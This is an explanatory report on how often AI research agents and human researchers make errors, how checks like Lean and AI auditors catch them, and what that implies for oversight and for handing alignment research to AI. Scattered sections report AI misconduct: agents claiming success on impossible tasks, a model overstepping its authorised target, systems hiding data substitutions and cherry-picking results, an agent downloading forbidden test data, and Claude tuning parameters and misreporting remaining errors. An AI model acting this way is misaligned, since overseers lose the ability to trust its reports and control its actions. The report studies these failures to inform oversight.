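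Althoubi's results seem to point the other way, since reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. But the comparisons differed because Althoubi switched reasoning on and off for the same problems, while models tend to reason longest on the problems they find hardest. Extra reasoning might remove many random errors on ordinary problems even though the longest attempts, on the hardest problems, are the most erratic.

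Real agents make some errors that vary between runs and others that recur. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a run could help only with the mixed group. In the macular degeneration experiment, the agent set the wrong boundary for the patient group in run after run, so a newer model would have to understand the boundary correctly to avoid that error.

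### Similar success with very different error counts

Models of about the same ability can make errors at very different rates while working on a task. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* gave three leading models from early 2026 the same scaffold, instructions and 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and the scientific literature.

| Model | Errors the software logged per run | Runs judged successful |
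|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 83.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had about 30 times as many logged errors as GPT-5.4, but the difference in success was small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap in errors was much smaller on easy tasks, where Claude and Gemini both averaged 0.27 errors per run. On medium-difficulty tasks, Claude averaged 4.14 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.12.

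Most of Claude's logged errors were tool errors, with 308 for its 350 tool calls, compared with ten for GPT-5.4's 301. Claude used Python for nearly all of its calls, while GPT-5.4 also searched the web and scientific databases. Claude's high error rate suggests that the model and the scaffold were badly matched, and a different scaffold might have changed the ranking. For instance, Claude may have been writing code in a form that the scaffold could not run.

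The gap was narrower for errors of reasoning. A search of the models' text for phrases of self-correction found 153 for Claude, 119 for Gemini and 51 for GPT-5.4. A low count can mean that a model reasoned carefully or that it didn't check its reasoning.

Capability alone therefore does not determine how many errors an agent makes during a run. The logged errors had little to do with answer quality. When the researchers trained several programs to predict success from features of a run, including its number of errors, none did better than always guessing the more common outcome. Many of the easier questions are about facts, such as the band gap of gallium arsenide, that a model can recall even if its tools fail. Claude's extra errors mostly slowed it down, with an average run taking 191 seconds compared with 40 for GPT-5.4.

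The success rates are less reliable than the error logs because other AI models judged the answers. Some tasks, such as proposing a new use for an existing drug, have no single right answer, and a judge might easily accept a plausible but wrong one. Any such errors would be among the roughly 87% of runs that passed.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

An agent that reports success on a task with no legitimate solution has either cheated or made a false claim. The agents that Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested sometimes reported success on such tasks once they had seen the expected answers.

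On a related test, GPT-6 Astra did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement of the newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes an evaluation that gives agents difficult or impossible tasks on which they could make progress by going beyond their authorised target. OpenAI designed the evaluation after a July 2026 security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

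A fall from 48% to zero is too large to be due to chance unless the test was tiny. The true rate for GPT-6 Astra may still be above zero. If an agent oversteps in none of 100 attempts, its true rate could be as high as about 3%. OpenAI also knew about this kind of failure before it released the new model, so it may have trained the model to avoid it. The model could do worse on failures that nobody anticipated.

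The test also covers only part of what matters in research. An agent can stay within its authorised limits and still falsely report that it has finished its work, a fault that *Into the Unknown* found to be common.

### Which errors have fallen

Reporting errors have fallen in the newest models, though not with every release. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra met more of the integrity criteria than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8 but described its work slightly less accurately. Opus 5.5 then did much better than either on the integrity criteria.

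Misleading omissions have not clearly become rarer. In Epoch AI's test, where models had to invent a training method, the write-ups by GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were no more candid than those by their predecessors. An agent can meet nearly all the integrity criteria in *Into the Unknown* and still give a misleading account of why its method worked.

Failures on well-specified tasks have fallen most consistently. Time horizons have grown with almost every major release, and the strongest agents' own mistakes explained relatively few of the mismatches that Kohler and colleagues found. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable, or crisp, tasks. METR based this mainly on a task of speeding up the training of a small language model and on information from Anthropic.

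Progress on tasks that need judgement is much less certain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results of several such tasks in METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automatic checks, which have driven progress in coding and mathematics, are harder to apply to these tasks.

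*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall at Epoch AI. The organisation gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Older models might have done far worse on the same tasks, so judgement may be improving too. But a model can have the highest benchmark scores and still make too many mistakes for an employer to accept its work unchecked.

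## Cases from mathematics and cryptography

Models have improved most on tasks with checkable answers, and formal proofs and solutions to cryptographic puzzles are among the easiest answers to check. Case reports from mathematics and cryptography therefore show what happens to human and AI errors when a check can show whether an answer is correct.

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions by fixed rules of logic. It cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

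Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An easy mistake is to state it for "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This slip does little harm, because Lean will reject any proof of the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem easier to prove is worse. If the statement covered only exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself could prove, Lean would accept the proof and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

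### Checking 15,000 pages of human mathematics

Groups are mathematical objects that describe symmetry, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof that the list of these building blocks is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had rewritten the proof in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version is 43.1 million lines long.

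The work exposed errors in the published arguments. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), most were minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Another 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result needed for the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom found another way to prove it, but mathematicians had relied on the flawed proof for 40 years.

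The 34 problems affected at most about 7% of the articles, since some articles may have contained more than one. This is a rough estimate of the error rate in human mathematics, because not every noteworthy problem is severe. It could also be too low, because where the agents replaced an argument with their own, they may have missed errors in the original.

An apparent error in a human proof can also be the AI system's mistake. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a similar project on a result about quantum computing. Agents and reviewers filed 25 notes about suspected mismatches between the paper and the Lean version. Nine turned out not to be mismatches. The team closed 13 by repairing the Lean version and three by correcting formal theorem statements.

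Axiom's finished proof does not show how often its agents made mistakes, because Lean rejected their faulty steps along the way. It also does not establish that the formal statement is right. The definitions behind that statement take up around 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. The best evidence for the definitions is the proof itself, because a badly defined group would probably have made the classification false, and Lean would then have rejected any proof of it.

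### Correct theorems with faulty papers

Yang–Mills theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof, checked by computer, that the pure quantum version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

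A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also criticised OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work the proof relies on. Missing credit is a reporting error that Lean does not check for. The agents that Epoch AI tested on inventing a training method made the same error.

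*Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove that a simple quantum field theory, in which particles do not interact, satisfies a standard list of conditions for quantum field theories. Lean can confirm that a theory meets the conditions, but physicists and mathematicians still have to choose them.

An earlier Lean file illustrates the risk. In *New Member*, Washburn (2025) announced a 9,250-line proof of both halves of the Yang–Mills problem, with no unproved steps, that used Washburn's own framework. The mass gap was still open more than a year later, so the formal statement presumably did not express the problem as mathematicians understand it.

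Even when the formal statement is right, the written paper may be wrong. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported that in September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty step with a valid one. The theorem is then proved, but the paper still contains the faulty step, which another mathematician might reuse.

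Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's Lean proof with the papers it cites. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof were narrower than the published versions or used different definitions, but none of the differences Asher investigated showed a mathematical error.

Sometimes the Lean code does not cover a paper's main result. OpenAI released hundreds of other AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases (13%), the code did not state the main theorem. One paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result of any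 paper that came with Lean code.

### Two mistaken beliefs in cryptography

AI has also corrected human beliefs about cryptography. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages that a team including researchers at Leiden University designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack on HAWK.

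The attack halved HAWK's effective key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the work of breaking a key. Halving a 128-bit strength would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK was not yet in use, so the weakness did not endanger any real messages.

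The reviewers who missed this attack were not necessarily careless. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) notes that reviewers had found several earlier candidates insecure, including one that researchers broke in about an hour on a laptop. Reviews like this are meant to find weaknesses before a method becomes a standard, but a review that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds an attack, because the reviewers may not have tried the right idea.

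Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to develop and verify the attack. People mainly managed the project and checked computations. They also had to correct the models, which tended to give up because they wrongly treated the problem as impossible. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, quotes some of their prompts from this research, which also produced an improved attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. One researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

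The other mistaken belief was about history. In 2000, the US government adopted a standard for digital signatures based on mathematical objects called elliptic curves. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the numbers, called seeds, that determined the curves, but did not explain where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to create a secret weakness. The best available explanation was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, who worked at the NSA, had generated the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". No such sentence existed, but people searched for it because of this recollection.

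In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that a Claude model had found the real source of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the computer's clock time. Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, and wrote a separate program to confirm it (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

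A coincidental match is practically impossible. Each seed is 20 bytes long, so it has about 10⁴⁸ possible values. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the generator produced 10,000 seeds for each possible starting second, there would be fewer than 10¹² candidates, and the chance of one matching a given seed by accident would be below one in 10³⁶.

The explanation is still incomplete, because the method produces about twice as many usable seeds as the government published, and Valsorda could not find a good reason why the others were left out. The old recollection was partly right, since it gave the year as 1997 and most of the starting times are from that year.

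### False proofs by AI

AI systems have also produced convincing proofs that were wrong. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five simple new problems in combinatorial optimisation, the study of choosing the best option from a huge number of combinations. The model produced nearly correct solutions to the three easier problems, and on one of them it refuted the researchers' conjecture. It failed on the two harder ones, where its faulty arguments looked convincing until the researchers examined them closely. Models have since proved far harder theorems, so this result is mainly of historical interest.

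On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, including the paper on Lech's conjecture, and introduced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The next day it withdrew three of them, none of which had come with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error, such as a minus where there should be a plus, had invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two failed as well because they used a construction from that manuscript.

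The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts. This figure counts only the errors that someone found within a day, when mathematicians had barely begun to read the papers, so it is not the manuscripts' error rate. It also depends on whether one counts manuscripts or mistakes, because a single mistake caused all three withdrawals.

### Why successes give no error rate

A confirmed success proves that a system can do something at least once, given enough computing power and human help, so it is good evidence of peak ability. Calculating an error rate also requires a count of the failures, as in the audits of AI-written papers. Announcements seldom say how many attempts failed, and a company that fails to find a weakness in a cipher has little reason to publicise the attempt.

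TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and organised the published results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems. But this does not show what happened on the other 3,600 or so. The model might have reported that it could not solve them, or it might have written a false proof for every one. If people filtered out the false proofs before publication, the published results would be the same in both cases, but the model's error rate would be zero in the first case and about 91% in the second.

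Even published successes can vary in quality. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls the attacks on HAWK and on the weakened AES cipher "very different in quality", although Anthropic announced them together.

A high error rate matters much less when a decisive check is available. Claude could have made a thousand wrong guesses about the source of the seeds without misleading anyone, because a wrong guess does not reproduce the published numbers. If only 10 of an agent's 100 attempted proofs are valid, Lean will accept those 10 and reject the other 90. A human reviewer who accepts every valid proof and catches 70% of the faulty ones would accept 27 faulty proofs along with the 10 valid ones, so 73% of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

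Most research has no check like Lean, so the same agent could contribute only correct theorems to mathematics and many false findings to economics while being equally careful in both.

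## Who catches the errors

Without a check like Lean, a reviewer has to find the mistakes in a piece of research by examining it. The reviewer may miss a real error or raise a false alarm by flagging something correct. A detection rate of 70% means a miss rate of 30%. Misses leave errors in the literature, while false alarms take time to investigate and can cast doubt on sound work.

Many tests measure only false alarms or only misses. AI checked a few dozen mathematics papers for Castillo-Ramirez and flagged five mistakes, including one in Castillo-Ramirez's own work. All five were real, but nobody knows how many it missed. Toda's experiment measured misses instead. Without substantial human guidance, AI systems failed to find the known errors in four economic theory papers. Four papers are too few to give a precise rate, since a checker that catches half of such errors would still miss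 all four about 6% of the time. The two results are compatible, because a checker that flags only the most obvious mistakes will raise few false alarms and miss many errors.

### Faults that a paper can hide

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how well a reviewer can detect faults from a paper alone. They looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems for automated machine learning research that ran on the much weaker models of 2025. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, picking a flattering measure of success, and running many experiments but reporting the ones with the best test scores.

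The systems had to predict whether strings of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule. Luo and colleagues invented the task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. In one experiment, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a sound method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs. It had sometimes replaced the supplied data with its own or used only part of it, without always disclosing this in its papers, but it had not trained on the test data.

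Another experiment tested how the systems chose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. A reader of the finished paper would see only the experiment the system picked.

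To measure how well each fault could be detected, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects per fault, half of which contained it. They gave an AI classifier running Gemini 2.5 Flash rules describing the fault and had it judge whether each project contained it, either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Detected, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Detected, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
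|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Flattering measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Best test scores reported | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

When given only the paper, the classifier did little better than chance, flagging 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. Adding the logs and code improved its detection of every fault, but it still flagged three in ten sound projects.

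A current model would probably do better. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults by hand, including cases of leaked data, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural faults. Even a perfect reader cannot recover information that a paper leaves out. The text-only referees in the society of 936 agents had the same difficulty, but an editor who read the code quickly found serious problems.

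### Searching the research record

How an agent stores its records also affects what a reviewer can find. The research system in *DiscoveryAgent* saves its code, data and reports at every step, and separate audit agents can search them. The system's developers took 50 claims from its work on classifying stars and 50 from each of two other agents' work on the same task. They altered half the claims to make the results look better, then asked AI auditors to find the altered ones.

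Each auditor's score is its F1, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of flags that are correct and *R* is the share of altered claims the auditor catches. A perfect auditor scores 1. Auditors running GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 when they had DiscoveryAgent's records. With only the report, they scored 0.268, the same as an auditor that raises no false alarms but catches about 15% of the altered claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditors probably flagged very few, since an inflated number usually looks as plausible as the true one.

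The auditors did less well with the other two agents' records. One report had raised a data coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and three of six auditors missed the change because the main summary only pointed to the file with the true value. Another report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

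The developers also tested whether an audit agent helps people find errors. They planted errors in an AI-written paper on predicting the effects of protein mutations and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Of the four reviewers given the paper and code, three found no planted errors and the fourth found one. The other four, who also had the saved records and an audit agent, found an average of 3.5.

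The difference is large, but each group had only four people. The second group had both the records and the audit agent, so it is unclear how much the agent helped beyond the records. In both groups, most of the reported problems did not match a planted error. Some may have been real errors that the AI had made on its own, and others false alarms.

All the planted errors misrepresented the code or logs, and an audit of the records should catch that kind of error best. The developers caution that their tests do not measure whether the science is correct. But an audit agent did trace one serious fault that nobody had planted. The research agent had downloaded held-out test data despite instructions not to, and the audit agent identified the round when it did so. The developers returned to the last checkpoint before that round, blocked the download and reran the later rounds.

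Records can also show which part of a system introduced an error. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three systems in which several agents search the web and write a cited report. It compared each agent's output with the material that agent had received, which is much easier than checking the final report against hundreds of web pages. In one system, AI-Q, the agent that wrote research notes made mistakes in 71% of its sampled sentences, and the coordinating agent that assembled the report made them in 31%. Yet the coordinating agent introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports.

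An audit of the notes alone would therefore have misled the developers about where the errors arose. When Hirsch and colleagues told the coordinating agent to avoid uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. The percentages are approximate because their AI checker agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences.

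### The 872 astrophysics errors

Deciding whether a published scientific claim is wrong is harder than comparing a paper with its records. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. The announcement described an audit of 50,000 papers, but Durrett points out that most received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text. That screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer check of 659 papers, beginning with the 200 most cited.

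Durrett's evidence that many of the claimed errors are the AI's own mistakes comes from Paul Torrey, the astrophysicist who rejected the first one on the list. Torrey looked at only a few of the claims, in papers he knew, so his review is good reason to distrust the total of 872 but not enough to estimate how many of the claimed errors are real. Handmer does not appear to have published a reply.

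Even a careful checker can raise mostly false alarms if real errors are rare. Suppose a paper makes 200 claims, one of which is wrong. A checker that catches 95% of wrong claims and flags only 2% of correct ones will raise about four false alarms for every real error it finds. If the 659 astrophysics papers also made 200 claims each, they would contain about 132,000 claims. A false alarm rate of 0.7% would produce more than 900 flags even if every claim were correct.

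Starting with the most-cited papers may have made this worse. Many specialists have read and built on those papers, so they probably contain fewer undiscovered major errors than obscure papers do.

Tests in which errors are common can overstate how reliable a classifier's flags will be when errors are rare. Half of the projects that Luo and colleagues gave their classifier were faulty, and when it had access to logs and code, about 72% of its flags were correct. If only one project in ten had been faulty, about 22% of its flags would have been correct.

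AI checkers have improved greatly at finding known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged matched a known error. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. In February 2026, the best models still missed one in six errors on Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's policy evaluation benchmark. Five months later, a model found 99% of them for the first time.

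False alarms are less well measured. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott got their 99% detection rate with Codex 5.6 Sol, but used an older model, Codex 5.5, to measure how many flags were correct. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article in a Russian science magazine, reports that Opus 5.5, the model behind the astrophysics list, scored 99% at finding methodological errors in clinical studies. It also reports that language models did better than people. A model with such a high score can still produce a long list of doubtful errors when it searches thousands of mostly correct claims.

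### Mistakes in the answer key

People raise false alarms about AI work too. In Sous (2026), *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, physicists reviewed answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. In most cases, the official solution, the grading or the wording of the question was at fault. After the physicists corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another.

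As models become more accurate, a larger share of their disagreements with an answer key will come from errors in the key. In *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, Tabarrok (2026) cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. If a model is wrong on 2% of questions and the key is independently wrong on 5%, the key is wrong in about 70% of their disagreements. A reviewer who always sided with the key would then reject more correct answers than wrong ones.

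### Accepting AI output unchecked

An error can also survive because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the science communicator Paul Sutter unknowingly presented AI hallucinations to colleagues, one of whom pointed out the problem. One case cannot show how common this is.

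Automation bias may also help explain why AI-assisted teams in the 2024 randomised trial found fewer than half as many major coding errors as human-only teams. But the trial did not record how carefully people checked ChatGPT's advice, and the AI-assisted teams may have spent time writing prompts that the other teams spent reading code. A direct test would give some reviewers an AI checker set up to miss certain errors, then compare how often they and unaided reviewers found those errors.

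Relying on a weak checker can be worse than having none. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 50% of errors and an AI checker independently catches 30%. Together they would catch 65% if the reviewer still read the whole paper, but at most 30% if the reviewer read only the flagged passages. If the checker caught 90% of errors, reading only the flagged passages would do less harm, lowering the combined rate from 95% to 90%, but the missed errors would all be ones the checker cannot find.

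A model's check of its own work can't replace an expert's. In Anthropic's *vibe physics* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a theoretical calculation. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. Schwartz found Claude sloppy enough that judging its accuracy required expertise in the field. Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match, and at one point it reported finding no more errors when much of the work was still unsound.

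People sometimes challenge an AI system's judgement. In the DiscoveryAgent experiment, one reviewer doubted an error the audit agent had flagged and pointed to a figure in the paper as evidence. The agent then found that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the flag.

### Matching the check to the error

Reporting errors are the easiest to catch if the agent has kept good records. The correct number is in the files, so an AI auditor can look for it and a person can confirm in minutes that the reported number doesn't match. The same records can also reveal some method errors, such as leaked test data or a discarded run.

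To catch execution errors, an AI checker can read much of the code or independently rewrite the analysis, but a person should confirm any flagged error that would change a main result.

Some method errors leave nothing unusual in the records. An agent may faithfully carry out a plan with the wrong control group, and only someone who understands the subject is likely to notice the mistake. The same is true of many interpretation errors. On 25 November 2026, a Stanford physicist published a paper, written with help from GPT-6 Astra, that claimed to have found a quantum theory of gravity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, shared it.

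The next day, Oppenheim (2026) argued in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper did not come close to establishing such a theory. The paper used an approach that had stalled in the 1980s, and Oppenheim found that the paper sidestepped a few of the big problems from that time and assumed away or did not mention the rest. Oppenheim needed only the text and enough knowledge of the field to notice what was missing. The objection would stand even if every calculation were correct, so an auditor who compared the paper with its logs would have had no reason to raise it.

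## What the evidence implies for oversight

How much people need to check AI systems' work depends on how often the systems make errors, how much they produce, how many of their errors reviewers catch, and how much harm the remaining errors do. So even if the systems make fewer errors than people, their work may not need less checking.

An invented example shows why the error rate alone is not enough to judge how much oversight is needed. Suppose people write 100 papers, 20 of them flawed, and AI agents write 1,000, 150 of them flawed. Suppose also that reviewers discard every flawed paper they catch and never reject a sound one.

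| | Human papers, reviewers catch half | AI papers, reviewers catch half | AI papers, reviewers catch a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers written | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flawed papers | 20 | 150 | 150 |
| Papers accepted | 90 | 925 | 970 |
| Flawed papers accepted | 10 | 75 | 120 |
| Flawed share of accepted papers | 11% | 8% | 12% |

If reviewers catch half of the flawed papers in both groups, an accepted AI paper is less likely to be flawed than an accepted human one. If they still catch half of the flawed human papers but only a fifth of the flawed AI papers, an accepted AI paper is slightly more likely to be flawed. The likelihoods are equal when reviewers catch about 29% of the flawed AI papers. These comparisons use the formula *e*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ed*) for the flawed share of accepted papers, where *e* is the error rate and *d* is the detection rate.

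Either way, far more flawed papers get through from AI agents than from people (75 or 120, compared with 10). To let through only 10, reviewers would have to catch 93% of the flawed AI papers while reading ten times as many papers as before. The share of papers that are flawed matters most to someone who relies on a single paper, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, while the total number of flawed papers matters more if one of them can spoil a conclusion that draws on the whole literature. The agents also produce 850 sound papers where people produce 80, and researchers might accept more flawed papers in exchange if their field recovers easily from wrong results.

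No study described so far measured detection rates on matched sets of human and AI papers, so it is unclear which AI column is closer to the truth. The detection rate could be lower for AI papers, given Bowkis and colleagues' arguments about unfamiliar and correlated errors, or higher if good logs are available.

### Severity, reversibility and correlation

The example treats every flawed paper as equally harmful, but some errors do much more damage because later work depends on them. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while assessing whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, and then kept going. Errors can also spread across a whole field. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually invent the measures that other agents try to improve. A flaw in such a measure would affect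 every study that used it, so an hour spent checking the measure could be more useful than an hour spent checking any one of those studies.

People also need to check more before a step they cannot undo. If an agent recommends the wrong setting for a computer simulation, a researcher can change it and run the simulation again. If it recommends the wrong dose for a clinical trial, patients may take the drug before anyone notices.

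Correlated errors are a further reason for caution. If all 75 flawed papers share a false assumption about one topic, they may be nearly everything written about it. Most topics would still have plenty of sound papers to contradict the flawed ones if the 75 were spread evenly over 50 topics.

Deliberate deception calls for oversight whatever the error rate, because a system that hides its faults on purpose could make very few ordinary mistakes.

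### When people could hand research over to agents

Clymer (2025) argues in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* that AI safety researchers should aim to make themselves obsolete. Clymer uses "passing the buck" to mean that AI agents do most of a company's AI research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. The agents do not have to be perfect, because the alternative is to keep human overseers, who have faults of their own.

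Clymer sets two conditions for replacing people with AI agents. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters to the task. They must also be about as safe as they appear, so that they will probably remain at least as safe as human researchers until the task is finished. If the agents made fewer research errors than people, that would meet only part of the first condition.

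Clymer expects the first condition to be fairly easy to test. Staff could work with the agents for months and see whose judgement turned out better. They could also remove recent safety research from a model's training data and see whether its agents rediscovered the results. The second condition is harder to verify. One of Clymer's arguments for it requires that the agents do not all go wrong together. If they are copies of one model, a bad idea that a human overseer might have noticed could spread through the whole group. The experiments on shared mistakes suggest that this requirement will be hard to meet, although they measured wrong answers rather than unsafe behaviour.

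Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes a similar milestone, at which AI systems safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. But Carlsmith does not think people must step back at that point. Human supervision might still make the work safer, even if the systems were much better researchers. People could evaluate the research as it appeared and intervene only when they found a problem, so the systems would not have to wait for approval.

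Carlsmith's conditions are that people can evaluate the research, can prevent sabotage or get good work despite it, and commit enough time, staff and computing power. Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments or formal methods can check. Agents doing that research could then develop better ways to evaluate conceptual work, which people can often test only by thinking about it. Carlsmith considers humanity's record on conceptual questions, such as those in philosophy, much weaker than its record in science.

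Bowkis and colleagues criticise a plan in which people give agents the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform them at all relevant alignment tasks. They based the plan loosely on proposals by Clymer, Carlsmith and others. In their view, agents must first reliably perform fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging what an honesty test on today's model implies about a more powerful one.

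Researchers have proposed two ways to train agents for research tasks that people struggle to grade, but both have unsolved problems. Developers could train an agent on a related task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But they can't confirm that it did if nobody can grade the new tests. Developers could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make more reliably. Some of these would still be difficult, and existing methods cannot properly recombine the smaller judgements when their uncertainties are correlated.

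The two sides disagree mainly about how anyone would know that agents had become better than people at everything relevant. In the comments on Clymer's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI system that can. Clymer replied that developers could train agents to imitate how careful people change their views in response to evidence, then let them reason for much longer than people can. Another commenter asked why good performance on tasks people can check should carry over to tasks they cannot check, a difficulty that Bowkis and colleagues also raise.

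Current agents do not meet the conditions on either view. Designing AI evaluations is a central task in safety research, and when models designed some for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

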